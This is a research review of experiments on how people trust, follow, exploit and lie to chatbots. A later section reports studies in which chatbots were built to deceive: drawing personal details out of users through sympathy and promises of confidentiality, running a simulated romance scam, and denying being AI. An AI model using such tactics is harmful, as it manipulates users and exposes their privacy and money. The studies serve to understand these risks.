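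In a well-known earlier case, people followed a robot that had just made mistakes. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided each participant to a room. It first took some of them into the wrong room and went round in circles, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). Artificial smoke then filled the corridor and set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked door participants had entered through. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, including the half who had seen it guide badly minutes before.

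Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, said that people seem to think such robots "know more about the world than they really do". That would be a case of inflated perceived intelligence, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. Participants may have sensed that they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. In simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

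### Advisers with good and bad records

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn how reliable a chatbot is. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" and answered those again. The advisor was an OpenAI language model, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for.

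In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, so the researchers could measure the effect of its earlier accuracy. Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation.

The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, ended with a question the student was unsure about. The third, with 420 students, ended with the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the model always argued for a wrong answer. The table gives the share of students who finished the fifth conversation agreeing with the model.

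| Final question | Feedback | Model always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (first experiment) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure (second experiment) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure and right (third experiment) | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Sure and right (third experiment) | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

Students relied much more on a model with a good record when they received feedback, but the record made no significant difference when they didn't. Chance would often produce a gap as large as the one between 38% and 48% (p = 0.35), so this gap does not show that students preferred the model with a bad record.

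Feedback protected students from a model that was consistently wrong, but a good record made a model's first mistake more dangerous. When a model that had been right four times gave a wrong answer, 67% of students abandoned a right answer they were almost certain of.

Students' opinions of the model did not always match how they used it. In the first experiment, those who had seen it make four errors rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them adopted its answer to the fifth question. In the second, students without feedback noticed that the always-right model made fewer errors than the others, but they did not follow it more.

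### Why high initial reliance points to prior belief

People relied heavily on the model from the first conversation, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to distrust it at first and rely on it more as it proved accurate. In a fourth experiment, which used the newer GPT-5, the model persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation. Among those for whom it was then right every time, it persuaded 90% in the last conversation, which was not a significant increase. Wrong answers had a clearer effect. In the first experiment, the share persuaded fell from 77% to 54% over four conversations when the model was right half the time, and from 56% to 35% when it was always wrong.

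In the first conversation, a participant knows nothing about the chatbot's record. If she follows its advice, she must be relying on something she already believed, such as that chatbots usually get science questions right, or on something in the conversation, such as a convincing argument. A strong prior belief that chatbots are right would also explain why errors changed people's reliance more than successes did, since people who already expect right answers learn little from receiving them.

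Hints without reasons help separate the effect of prior belief from the effect of argument. About half of the students in the third experiment saw only a message from an "LLM Assistant" that named one option as the correct answer, whether or not it was, without explaining why. When the first hint contradicted a student's answer, the student switched about 30% of the time. Students were about 87% sure of their answers to these early questions, and the researchers' formula for random switching gives a rate of only 6% or 7%. Since the assistant had no track record yet and gave no argument, most of the difference probably came from students expecting it to be right.

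The conversations greatly increased students' reliance on the model. Among students who received feedback, the first conversation persuaded 61% of those who disagreed with the model when it argued for a wrong answer and 74% when it argued for a right one. Prior belief therefore explains only part of the reliance. That belief may also have been about the experiment rather than AI, since students may have assumed that researchers would usually supply good advice. The experiment cannot rule this out because no one received a bare hint from a person.

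Trust may also grow a little with experience. Persuasion rose from 83% in the first conversation to 90% in the last, but this understates the change because the model argued for the truth more often in the first conversation, and true claims were more persuasive. When the researchers compared conversations in which the model was equally likely to be arguing for the truth, persuasion rose from 74% to 90%. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and another version of it gave a weaker result.

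### Language models and human advisers

In the fourth experiment, some participants discussed the questions with GPT-5 and others with another participant. Both kinds of adviser argued for answers they had been assigned. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time, including conversations in which they had agreed from the start. Among people whose adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, the model persuaded 83% and the human persuaded 50%.

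The difference does not show that people trusted the model because it was AI. The researchers called both the model and the human advisers "an advisor", without saying which was which. Afterwards, 94% of those who had talked to the model thought their adviser was AI, but so did 53% of those who had talked to a person. People with a human adviser were persuaded at similar rates whether they thought the adviser was human (51%) or AI (47%, p = 0.64). Participants formed these beliefs themselves, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment that assigns the labels, but it gives no sign that thinking an adviser was AI made the advice more persuasive.

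The model wrote better arguments than the human advisers. Its typical message was about four times as long, and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. Even when arguing for the right answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations and the model in about 5%. One human adviser claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. This may explain why a good record helped the model but not the humans, since being right for bad reasons does not make someone seem much more reliable.

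Across the four experiments, people were more likely to adopt the model's answer when it flattered them, and this held even for flattery in its first message. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so the link may not be causal. Yazan and colleagues similarly found that people agreed more with a warm chatbot's wrong answers.

True arguments were more persuasive than false ones only when people were confident in their answers. When someone was 90% sure of her answer, the model was about 17 percentage points more likely to persuade her if it was arguing for the truth. When she was 50% sure, the difference was about one point. Confident people probably have more knowledge to check an argument against. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no better at resisting persuasion about it, although those who enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat better.

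### Errors planted in reasoning puzzles

Participants in those experiments had to talk to the adviser, but Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let people choose whether to consult a chatbot. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants in all and used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the solver has to find the price of the ball. Many people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

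The survey included a chat window with GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short explanation. Participants could ignore the chatbot or reject its answers.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot, which they opened for just over half of the puzzles. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. They were also more confident, at 77% compared with 65%, and their confidence did not fall significantly if they happened to receive more wrong answers.

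Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people use a tool as part of their own reasoning. But they inferred surrender from the answers people gave, so someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing would count as having surrendered, just like someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation.

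The experiments also do not show why people follow a chatbot's wrong answers. The chatbot's manner and description were the same for every participant, and Freire and colleagues point out that the experiments did not test whether humanlike cues cause the behaviour.

### What the 73% and 80% figures measure

News reports give different figures for how often people followed the wrong answers. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports 80%, while Kyle Orland's Ars Technica article *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking* reports 73.2%. Both figures come from Shaw and Nave's paper. The 80% figure, 79.8% before rounding, covers only the first experiment, while the 73.2% figure combines all three, including a group that received payment and feedback and followed wrong answers less often.

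Both percentages count only the puzzles for which the participant opened the chat, as Shaw confirmed for the 80% figure in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. In the first experiment, people opened the chat for 52.8% of the puzzles on which it would give a wrong answer, and when they did, they followed that answer 79.8% of the time. They therefore followed wrong advice on about 42% of all the puzzles on which the chatbot would have been wrong.

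Even this overstates the harm, because the chatbot gave the wrong answer that people tend to think of themselves. Having a wrong chatbot available lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, from 45.8% to 31.5%. If it affected only the 52.8% of puzzles for which people opened the chat, about 27 right answers were lost per 100 of those puzzles. In most of the other cases where people followed wrong advice, they would probably have got the puzzle wrong anyway.

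| Measure in the first experiment | Rate |
|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, when the chat was open | 80% |
| Followed wrong advice, on all puzzles where the chatbot would be wrong | 42% |
| Right answers lost to wrong advice, when the chat was open (estimate) | 27% |

Correct advice raised accuracy more than wrong advice lowered it. People whose chatbot was wrong half the time averaged about 51% accuracy (71.0% with correct advice and 31.5% with wrong advice), which was still better than people working alone. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, access to the chatbot would lower their accuracy only if it was wrong on more than about 64% of the puzzles.

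### Trust in AI

People who reported more trust in AI opened the chat more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first experiment, people whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. People who did better on a short reasoning test were less likely to follow wrong answers in that experiment. The second experiment replicated the link with trust but not the one with reasoning ability.

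Trust is closer than reasoning ability to the beliefs this report covers, but it is not the same as perceived intelligence, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. Participants also filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so those who had relied on the chatbot throughout, and never learned that it was wrong, may have reported more trust as a result.

Hurrying does not seem to be the main reason people follow a chatbot's wrong answers. In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. This reduced their accuracy, but once they had opened the chat, they followed its wrong answers about as often as participants with no time limit (72% compared with 75%).

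### Payment and feedback

In the third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and told them immediately whether each answer was right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, and followed right advice slightly more often. They were therefore better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just less trusting of the chatbot. They also did much better on a puzzle they had to solve without the chatbot, so part of the improvement probably came from thinking harder.

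The experiment cannot separate the effects of payment and feedback because the same people received both. Jones and colleagues varied only feedback and offered no payment for accuracy. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro varied payment and gave no feedback. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the model Step 3.5 Flash almost always got wrong.

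Access to the model almost stopped people from admitting they didn't know an answer. In the fourth of these experiments, unpaid people without the model declined to answer 32% of the time, compared with 2% for people who had it. Across the experiments, unpaid people got 9% of the questions right with the model and 28% right without it. In the experiment that measured confidence, unpaid people with the model had a confidence of 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for those without it, although they were right less often.

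Other participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. They asked the model for help less often and got somewhat more questions right, but still declined only 8% of the time in the fourth experiment. On those figures, people with the model would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for people without it. In a further experiment, the model's answers appeared automatically, as they might in a search engine, and people declined just as rarely.

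| What people received | Behaviour measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback (Jones and colleagues) | Persuaded by a model that had always been wrong | 48% | 21% |
| Payment and feedback (Shaw and Nave) | Followed a wrong answer after opening the chat | 80% | 58% |
| Payment (Marcoccia and colleagues) | Answered correctly with access to a model that was usually wrong | 11% | 16% |

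Feedback seems to help people reject a chatbot's wrong answers more than small payments do, although the tasks and measures differ too much for a precise comparison. This may be because people who follow wrong answers expect them to be right. Payment gives them a reason to be careful, but only feedback gives them evidence that the chatbot is wrong.

### When following a wrong answer is reasonable

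A person can follow a wrong answer without reasoning badly. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, discusses an earlier experiment in which researchers told participants that an AI was 85% accurate and arranged the practice questions to match that figure. They then lowered its accuracy to about 60%. When the AI was wrong, participants did worse than people working without it, which the researchers called a bias. Collins replies that participants had good reason to believe what they had been told, and that using the AI also made them more accurate when it was right.

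Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, turn this objection into a general test. Researchers can call a decision flawed only if a perfectly rational person could have worked out the best choice from the information participants received. By this standard, taking an umbrella because of a rain forecast is not a mistake, even if the day turns out dry. Of 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in decisions made with AI, only 10 gave at least one group of participants enough information to work out the best choice.

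The objection applies strongly to people who received no feedback. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the model's answers matched each participant's on two of the first four questions and differed on the other two, regardless of the model's accuracy. Participants who only counted agreements could not have told a perfect adviser from a useless one. Their own confidence was also a poor guide, since 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Under the decision model described earlier, participants should follow an adviser they have good reason to think is more accurate than they are.

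The 61% who followed the always-wrong model after feedback in the first experiment are harder to defend. If a model is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a six in a million chance of getting four questions in a row wrong. Even someone who thought very highly of chatbots at the start should have concluded that something was wrong with this one. On a two-option question, they could then have done well by choosing the answer it didn't give.

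Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be the best choice when a system is more accurate than its user. But surrender can cause harm even when it is reasonable. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on financial, dietary or career advice may come late, and that people often cannot tell whether the advice caused the result. On some historical or personal questions, they may never find out whether the chatbot was right.

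Someone may therefore form a belief about a chatbot that is accurate for tasks where she can see its mistakes, then apply that belief to tasks where she can't. In Lee and See's terms, her trust has too little functional specificity, meaning it doesn't vary enough between tasks, but she may have no way of correcting it.

### Planted errors and ordinary ones

The chatbots in these experiments were wrong far more often than current models usually are, because researchers told them to argue for wrong answers or chose questions they were likely to get wrong. When Marcoccia and colleagues put their film questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newer models were often right, although all three failed on the hardest question. The experiments therefore show how people respond to a chatbot's error, but not how many errors they would accept in ordinary use.

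Suppose a person asks a chatbot 1,000 questions and follows 80% of its wrong answers. She follows 400 wrong answers if the chatbot is wrong half the time, but only 40 if it is wrong 5% of the time. In the second case, the 950 right answers may help her far more than those 40 hurt her.

She might not follow the same share of wrong answers in both cases. People may stop looking for errors when errors are rare, and in the experiments with feedback, a perfect record made the next wrong answer more persuasive. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than ordinary ones, because ordinary errors tend to occur on hard questions that the user can't answer either. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent if the AI were usually right.

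People can also be much harder to mislead. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from AI systems. When teams started with the right answer, wrong advice misled them only 1.7% of the time, and they missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from right advice. The 1.7% is low partly because the total includes times when the AI gave them no reason to change. When two AI systems gave the same wrong answer, teams gave up a right one more than 10% of the time.

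## Experiments in which people exploit or deceive machines

In several experiments where people could gain by doing so, they took advantage of a machine's cooperation more often than a person's, and they lied to machines more than to people. Feeling less guilty and less judged may both contribute, but researchers have mostly compared machines with people instead of changing what participants believe about one machine.

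### A game with a temptation to exploit

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, used these payoffs, with each point worth two cents:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 70 points each | 0 for you, 100 for your partner |
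| You defect | 100 for you, 0 for your partner | 30 points each |

Defecting earns a player more whatever the partner does, but both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A player may defect out of greed or because she fears that her partner will. To tell these motives apart, the researchers asked participants what they expected their partner to do. A player who expects cooperation and defects anyway is exploiting her partner.

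The researchers also used a trust game with the same payoffs, in which the players took turns. If the first player defected, both got 30 points and the game ended. If the first player cooperated, the second could either cooperate, for 70 points each, or defect, taking 100 and leaving the first with nothing. The second player knew that the first had cooperated, so fear of being exploited could not explain defecting.

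### Expecting cooperation without returning it

The trust game had 403 players and the Prisoner's Dilemma had 201. Each person played once, with either a human or an AI. Those paired with an AI read that its developers wanted it to reason much as people do. The AI cooperated as often as human players had.

| Share of participants | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game: second players who expected cooperation | 79% | 83% |
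| Trust game: second players who cooperated | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: players who expected cooperation | 59% | 52% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: players who cooperated | 49% | 36% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a human, but returned it less often. This doesn't seem to be because they wanted to beat the machine. In another game, a player who defected against a cooperative partner would outscore the partner but earn fewer points than if both had cooperated. The 205 people who played it cooperated about as often with an AI (80%) as with a human (86%).

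Still, about a third of second players gave up 60 cents to cooperate with a machine that could not benefit from the money. The theory of automatic social responses would predict some such restraint.

If people exploit AI because they expect it to cooperate, a reputation for kindness could lead them to exploit it more. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) raises this concern about rules that would require AI systems to cooperate with every user.

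### Differences by country and by the machine's gender

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated both games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the 604 Americans in the earlier study. Among second players in the trust game, 56% of the Japanese cooperated with an AI and 66% with a human, but the difference was not significant. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 42% cooperated with an AI and 41% with a human.

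These results do not show that people in Japan treat AI and humans alike. If the true gap there were as small as the observed one, a study of this size would have had only a 23% chance of detecting it. There is stronger evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States, although that evidence comes mainly from the trust game.

Labelling a partner as a human rather than a bot did not significantly affect cooperation in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2024). In the study, 402 people in the United Kingdom played the Prisoner's Dilemma with a series of partners labelled as humans or bots, and most of the labels also gave a gender. Participants cooperated with partners labelled as humans 52% of the time and with those labelled as bots 49% of the time.

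Participants had different reasons for defecting against humans and bots. When they defected against a human, they had expected cooperation in 29.5% of cases, compared with 40.6% against a bot. They therefore exploited their partner, by defecting when they expected cooperation, in about 14% of all decisions with humans and about 21% with bots. Exploitation made up the largest share of defections when the partner was a bot labelled female.

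Bazazi and colleagues conclude that giving AI a gender can increase cooperation, because earlier studies with genderless machines found larger gaps between cooperation with humans and with machines. But people cooperated about equally with humans (49.0%) and bots (48.5%) whose label said they did not identify with a gender. Something else may therefore explain the small gap, such as the country, the date (July 2023) or having everyone play with both humans and bots.

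### Lying to a person or a machine

Players defect openly in these games, but another experiment gave people a chance to lie. For *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) asked 468 people to flip a coin ten times in private and report the results. Each reported win paid two Swiss francs (about $2), and nobody could check the flips. Some participants reported to a researcher by voice call or text chat. Others used an online form or an automated voice system that played recordings of the researchers.

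Honest participants would report wins about half the time. With the automated voice, people reported wins 60.1% of the time. The extra 10.1 percentage points must have come from the 50% of flips that lost, so people lied about roughly 20% of their losing flips.

| Participants reported to | Wins reported | Losing flips reported as wins |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher, by voice call | 53.8% | 7.6% |
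| A researcher, by text chat | 55.9% | 11.8% |
| An automated voice | 60.1% | 20.2% |
| An online form | 61.7% | 23.4% |

People lied roughly as much to a machine with a human voice as on a form. But the researchers collected these data in 2013 and 2014, and a recorded request for results is much less humanlike than a current chatbot.

In *Would I lie to you?*, Biener and Waeber (2024) compared a chatbot with a human and varied how much agency each seemed to have, roughly the ability to think and act for oneself. Signs of agency made people more honest with the human but not with the chatbot. People were as honest on an ordinary online form as when chatting with a human, so the absence of a person does not always lead to more lying. This conflicts with the coin-flipping results.

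A machine that seems to be watching may deter cheating more than one that merely sounds human. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025) cite experiments in which people cheated less in front of a robot or digital avatar that seemed aware of the situation than when they were alone.

### Detection and punishment

Second players in the trust game made their choice openly, and the game then ended, so neither a human nor an AI could retaliate. The results are therefore hard to explain by beliefs that a machine can't catch people or won't retaliate, though such beliefs might lead people to treat machines worse in other situations.

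Protte and Mir Djawadi ran an experiment with 170 students in Germany in which lies could be detected and punished. Each student drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 and reported the number on a computer. One winner per session would receive €15 times the reported number, unless a check led to a penalty for lying. Either an experimenter or a computer program carried out the checks, using the same rules. Higher reported numbers were more likely to trigger a check, and bigger lies were more likely to bring a penalty.

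Nearly all the cards were 2s. A winner who honestly reported a 2 would get €30. One who reported a 6 instead would get €90 unless penalized, which cut the prize to €15. The chance of a check was 60%, and a checked winner had a two-thirds chance of a penalty. Lying therefore gave a 40% chance of €15 and a 60% chance of €90, or €60 on average. Some students knew these rules, while others knew only that a human or a machine would decide.

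| Who checked, and whether students knew the rules | Honest | Lied, but reported less than 6 | Lied and reported 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, rules known | 52% | 35% | 13% |
| Machine, rules known | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| Human, rules hidden | 61% | 19% | 21% |
| Machine, rules hidden | 42% | 11% | 47% |

Far more students told the biggest possible lie to the machine than to a human when they didn't know the odds, but who did the checking made little difference when they knew them. Most students in every group said that humans made more errors than machines, so they probably weren't lying because they thought the machine was bad at catching them. This is some evidence that thinking a machine is capable doesn't always deter people from deceiving it.

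The evidence is limited because each group had only about 40 students. The main comparison under hidden rules covered only those who lied, 17 with a human checker and 22 with a machine. After the students had reported their numbers, the researchers asked them about errors in general, not how likely they had thought they were to get caught.

### Feeling judged

In an experiment by Maréchal and colleagues, 20.9% of people who reported to a machine claimed eight or more wins, compared with 8.4% of those who reported to a person. Honest reporting would produce about 5.5%. Claims of six or seven wins, which are easier to believe, were about equally common in both groups. The researchers think people lie less to a person because they care what that person thinks of them. Fear of punishment is a less likely explanation, because people who disliked taking risks did not lie less than others.

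This could also explain why the type of checker made no difference when the German students knew the rules. They all typed their reports into a computer, so even those with a human checker did not have to lie to anyone directly.

Espartel, Rohden and Araújo (2026), in *No one is watching*, asked people directly whether they would feel judged. In one experiment, 128 people imagined that a system error had given them an extra £200 off a computer. Those dealing with an AI agent were more inclined to keep the money than those dealing with an employee (5.41 compared with 4.74 on a seven-point scale), and they worried less about making a bad impression.

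The paper's estimates attribute only 0.35 of the 0.67-point difference to feeling less judged, although the paper concludes that this feeling explains all of it. The remaining difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was small. The researchers also measured how judged people felt but did not vary it experimentally, so a person's general honesty could affect both answers.

In a second experiment, with 241 people, some read that the company audited its discounts and would find the error. This information did not significantly change the gap between the AI and the employee, which is further evidence that beliefs about detection do not explain it. However, all these decisions were hypothetical.

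### Guilt and the belief that a machine can feel

Guilt could restrain people even when nobody is judging them. In the two-country comparison, participants rated their guilt from 0 to 6 after learning the outcome. Those who had exploited an AI averaged 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Americans who had exploited a human averaged 1.5.

People exploited AI less in the country where they felt more guilt about doing so. But the guilt averages leave out anyone whose guilt stopped them from exploiting their partner, and people who had just taken the money may have played down their guilt to justify taking it. Karpus and colleagues acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. They cite another study in which Japanese people were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can have emotions, but did not ask their own participants about this.

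People may also feel little guilt because the AI's loss harms nobody. In the 2021 study, Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI earned money for the institution it represented, and they still readily exploited it in the trust game. However, that money went to an institution rather than a particular person, and the 2025 paper cites research in which people shared more with a computer when they knew a human received its earnings.

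Findings on the role of guilt in dishonesty are mixed. Espartel and colleagues reject the guilt people expect to feel as the explanation for their results, but they cite four earlier studies of customers in which it played a part.

None of these experiments kept the machine the same while changing whether people believed it could feel. Oudah and colleagues (2024) came closer to distinguishing experience from intelligence. According to the title of their paper, as cited in *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025), perceived experience influences altruism towards machines, while perceived agency influences trust in them. That fits the theory that people treat a machine better when they believe it can feel, although being generous to a machine is not the same as refraining from exploiting it.

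### From games to real attacks

These experiments measure how people behave when exploiting a machine is easy and nearly harmless. In the trust game, the second player gained 60 cents by choosing one of two options that the rules allowed. In contrast, someone attempting a jailbreak has to find a way around a refusal, may break the provider's rules, and can keep trying after each failure. The games therefore provide little evidence about attackers' skill or persistence.

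The participants were also people who had signed up for a paid study, with no known wish to cause harm. People who choose to attack may differ from the average participant. In a second experiment by Maréchal and colleagues, 380 people reported ten coin flips online and then chose whether to report another ten by form or by calling a researcher. Each additional win they had claimed made them 3.8 percentage points more likely to choose the form, so someone who claimed ten wins would be about 19 points more likely to choose it than someone who claimed five.

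Dishonest people may seek out machines, but experiments that assign partners at random cannot detect this. Guilt and fear of judgement may also restrain dishonest people less than they restrain others. If so, persuading people that a chatbot has feelings might make ordinary users more considerate but have little effect on determined attackers.

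## Experiments with chatbots that deceive people in conversation

Chatbots designed to deceive have got people to reveal personal information and install an app. Telling people they are talking to AI usually does little to reduce its influence, but telling them the AI's goal can reduce it considerably.

### Collecting personal information

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot could get people to reveal personal details they would not otherwise give. They told 502 people that the study was about their experience with a chatbot, and explained its real purpose only afterwards. Each person talked with one of four types of chatbot about any subject they liked. A language model then counted the personal details in each conversation.

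| Chatbot | Instructions | Personal details revealed | Perceived privacy risk | People found to have given false details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Chat normally | Fewest, often none | Lower | 3 |
| Reciprocal | Help, show sympathy, then ask for details | More | Lower | 4 |
| User-benefit | Help, then ask for details | Most | Higher | 17 |
| Direct | Ask openly for details | Most | Higher | 16 |

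The sociable, "reciprocal" chatbot got more information out of people than the benign one, but less than the blunter "direct" and "user-benefit" chatbots. Participants trusted it about as much as the benign chatbot and found its questions just as relevant. They showed discomfort in 34% of conversations with the direct chatbot and 19% with the user-benefit one, but nobody reported any with the reciprocal one.

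The blunter chatbots also collected more false information, which counted towards their totals. The last column comes from a sample of 70 people who admitted giving false details. The researchers could check 41 of these admissions, mostly against recruitment records, and confirmed 40. These numbers are too small to show whether the blunter chatbots still collected more without the false details.

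The reciprocal chatbot seemed less risky even though it asked for information about as often as the other two chatbots that sought it. Participants' comments suggest that its questions followed more naturally from what they had said. By contrast, when someone wanted career advice, the user-benefit chatbot asked for their name and age. The reciprocal chatbot also promised confidentiality, which could have made it seem safer even without any warmth. The experiment tested sympathy, personal stories and reassurance together, so it cannot show which of them mattered.

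The benign chatbot rarely asked questions, so the comparison with it partly shows that people answer questions when asked. A separate test with an ordinary form suggests that conversation matters too. Only 24% of people gave any personal details on the form, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to a chatbot that tried to get them.

Participants knew they were talking to AI, so the chatbots did not need to pass as human to get personal details. However, participants most often gave their age, hobbies and country, and the experiment does not show that they would have given a stranger's chatbot their bank details.

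### A simulated romance scam

In a romance-baiting scam, criminals build an emotional relationship with someone by message, often over weeks, and then persuade them to put money into a fake investment platform. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) simulated the relationship-building stage with 22 people, mostly from a university community. For seven days, participants exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They thought both were people, but one was an AI system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

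The human partners had six hours of training. They and the AI followed similar plans based on scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversations platonic. Afterwards, participants rated both partners on three standard questionnaires about trust and connection.

The AI received higher trust scores overall (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and was not significant for reliability (p = 0.076). Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI. One participant called it "a very good listener", and another found its company "almost addictive".

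On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, as a stand-in for the scammer's request to invest. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people) and the human partners 18% (about four). The evidence for a difference is weak, although Gressel and colleagues call it significant. Every participant received both requests, so the significance depends on how many people agreed to both. In a standard exact test, the difference would be significant only if all four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI's.

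The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human partners recommended a puzzle app, so some participants may have preferred the productivity app itself. Installing an app risks far less than investing savings. Real scammers have more practice than the human partners had, although real victims may be easier to deceive than university staff and students.

Some participants suspected that their partner was AI, but nearly all of them decided it was human after it denied being AI or made an excuse for a mistake. The researchers also told three models to play a human character and asked them whether they were AI. None admitted it in 300 attempts. Those models are now old, but the result shows why a denial is poor evidence that a partner is human.

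When participants learned that one of their partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. The conversations must have contained some clues, but participants seem to have explained them away until they had a reason to look for them.

Interviews with people who had worked in scam compounds suggest that the experiment gave AI a larger role than criminals did at the time. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish or draft messages. None described AI running the whole relationship-building stage by itself.

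### Opening up to a "human" chatbot

In *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues tested whether people reveal more when they think they are talking to a human. They had 22 adults talk to two chatbots that followed the same script, introducing one as a human research assistant called Sam and the other as "Chatbot D12". Dolan (2025) reports in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* that people wrote longer answers to Sam and found Sam more comforting.

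Most participants suspected that both partners were chatbots, so a firm belief that Sam was human cannot explain the result. Laban suggests that introducing Sam as human was enough to prompt a more social response. But Sam was also presented as a member of the research team, and people may write more for a researcher than for a program. Participants did not trust Sam significantly more than D12, and they expressed stronger emotions to D12.

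*Digital Confessions* reports a larger experiment in which 286 people talked to either a human or a chatbot. Those who talked to the human did not rate what they had revealed as more intimate. The two results can both be right because length and intimacy are different measures, and a long answer about work may be less intimate than a short one about a serious illness.

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of labelling a partner as human or AI from the effect of what the partner wrote. They had 492 students exchange answers to personal questions with a supposed partner. The partner's answers had been prepared in advance by either real students or PaLM 2, a Google model that generated fictional students. Participants then rated how close they felt to their partner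 by choosing one of nine pictures of overlapping circles.

In conversations about emotional subjects, participants who thought they were talking to a person felt closer to the AI (4.48 out of 9) than to real students (3.85). The AI's answers contained more words about the self, feelings and relationships, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words. The AI's personal stories were made up, but they seemed to build closeness much as real ones do.

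Labelling the partner as AI reduced closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and led people to write less. People who saw the label still felt closer to their partner after the conversation than before it. The paper's title says that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", but the label did not significantly change the difference between the AI's answers and the students' (p = 0.155). The researchers also ran a trust game with real money, but nearly half the participants sent the maximum amount, so the game could not show whether feeling closer made people risk more.

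### AI labels and persuasion

Labelling a message as AI-generated seems to affect what people say about it more than how much it persuades them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes mixed results from earlier studies. In one, people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought AI had written them. In another, people considered an AI adviser less competent but were just as willing to use its advice.

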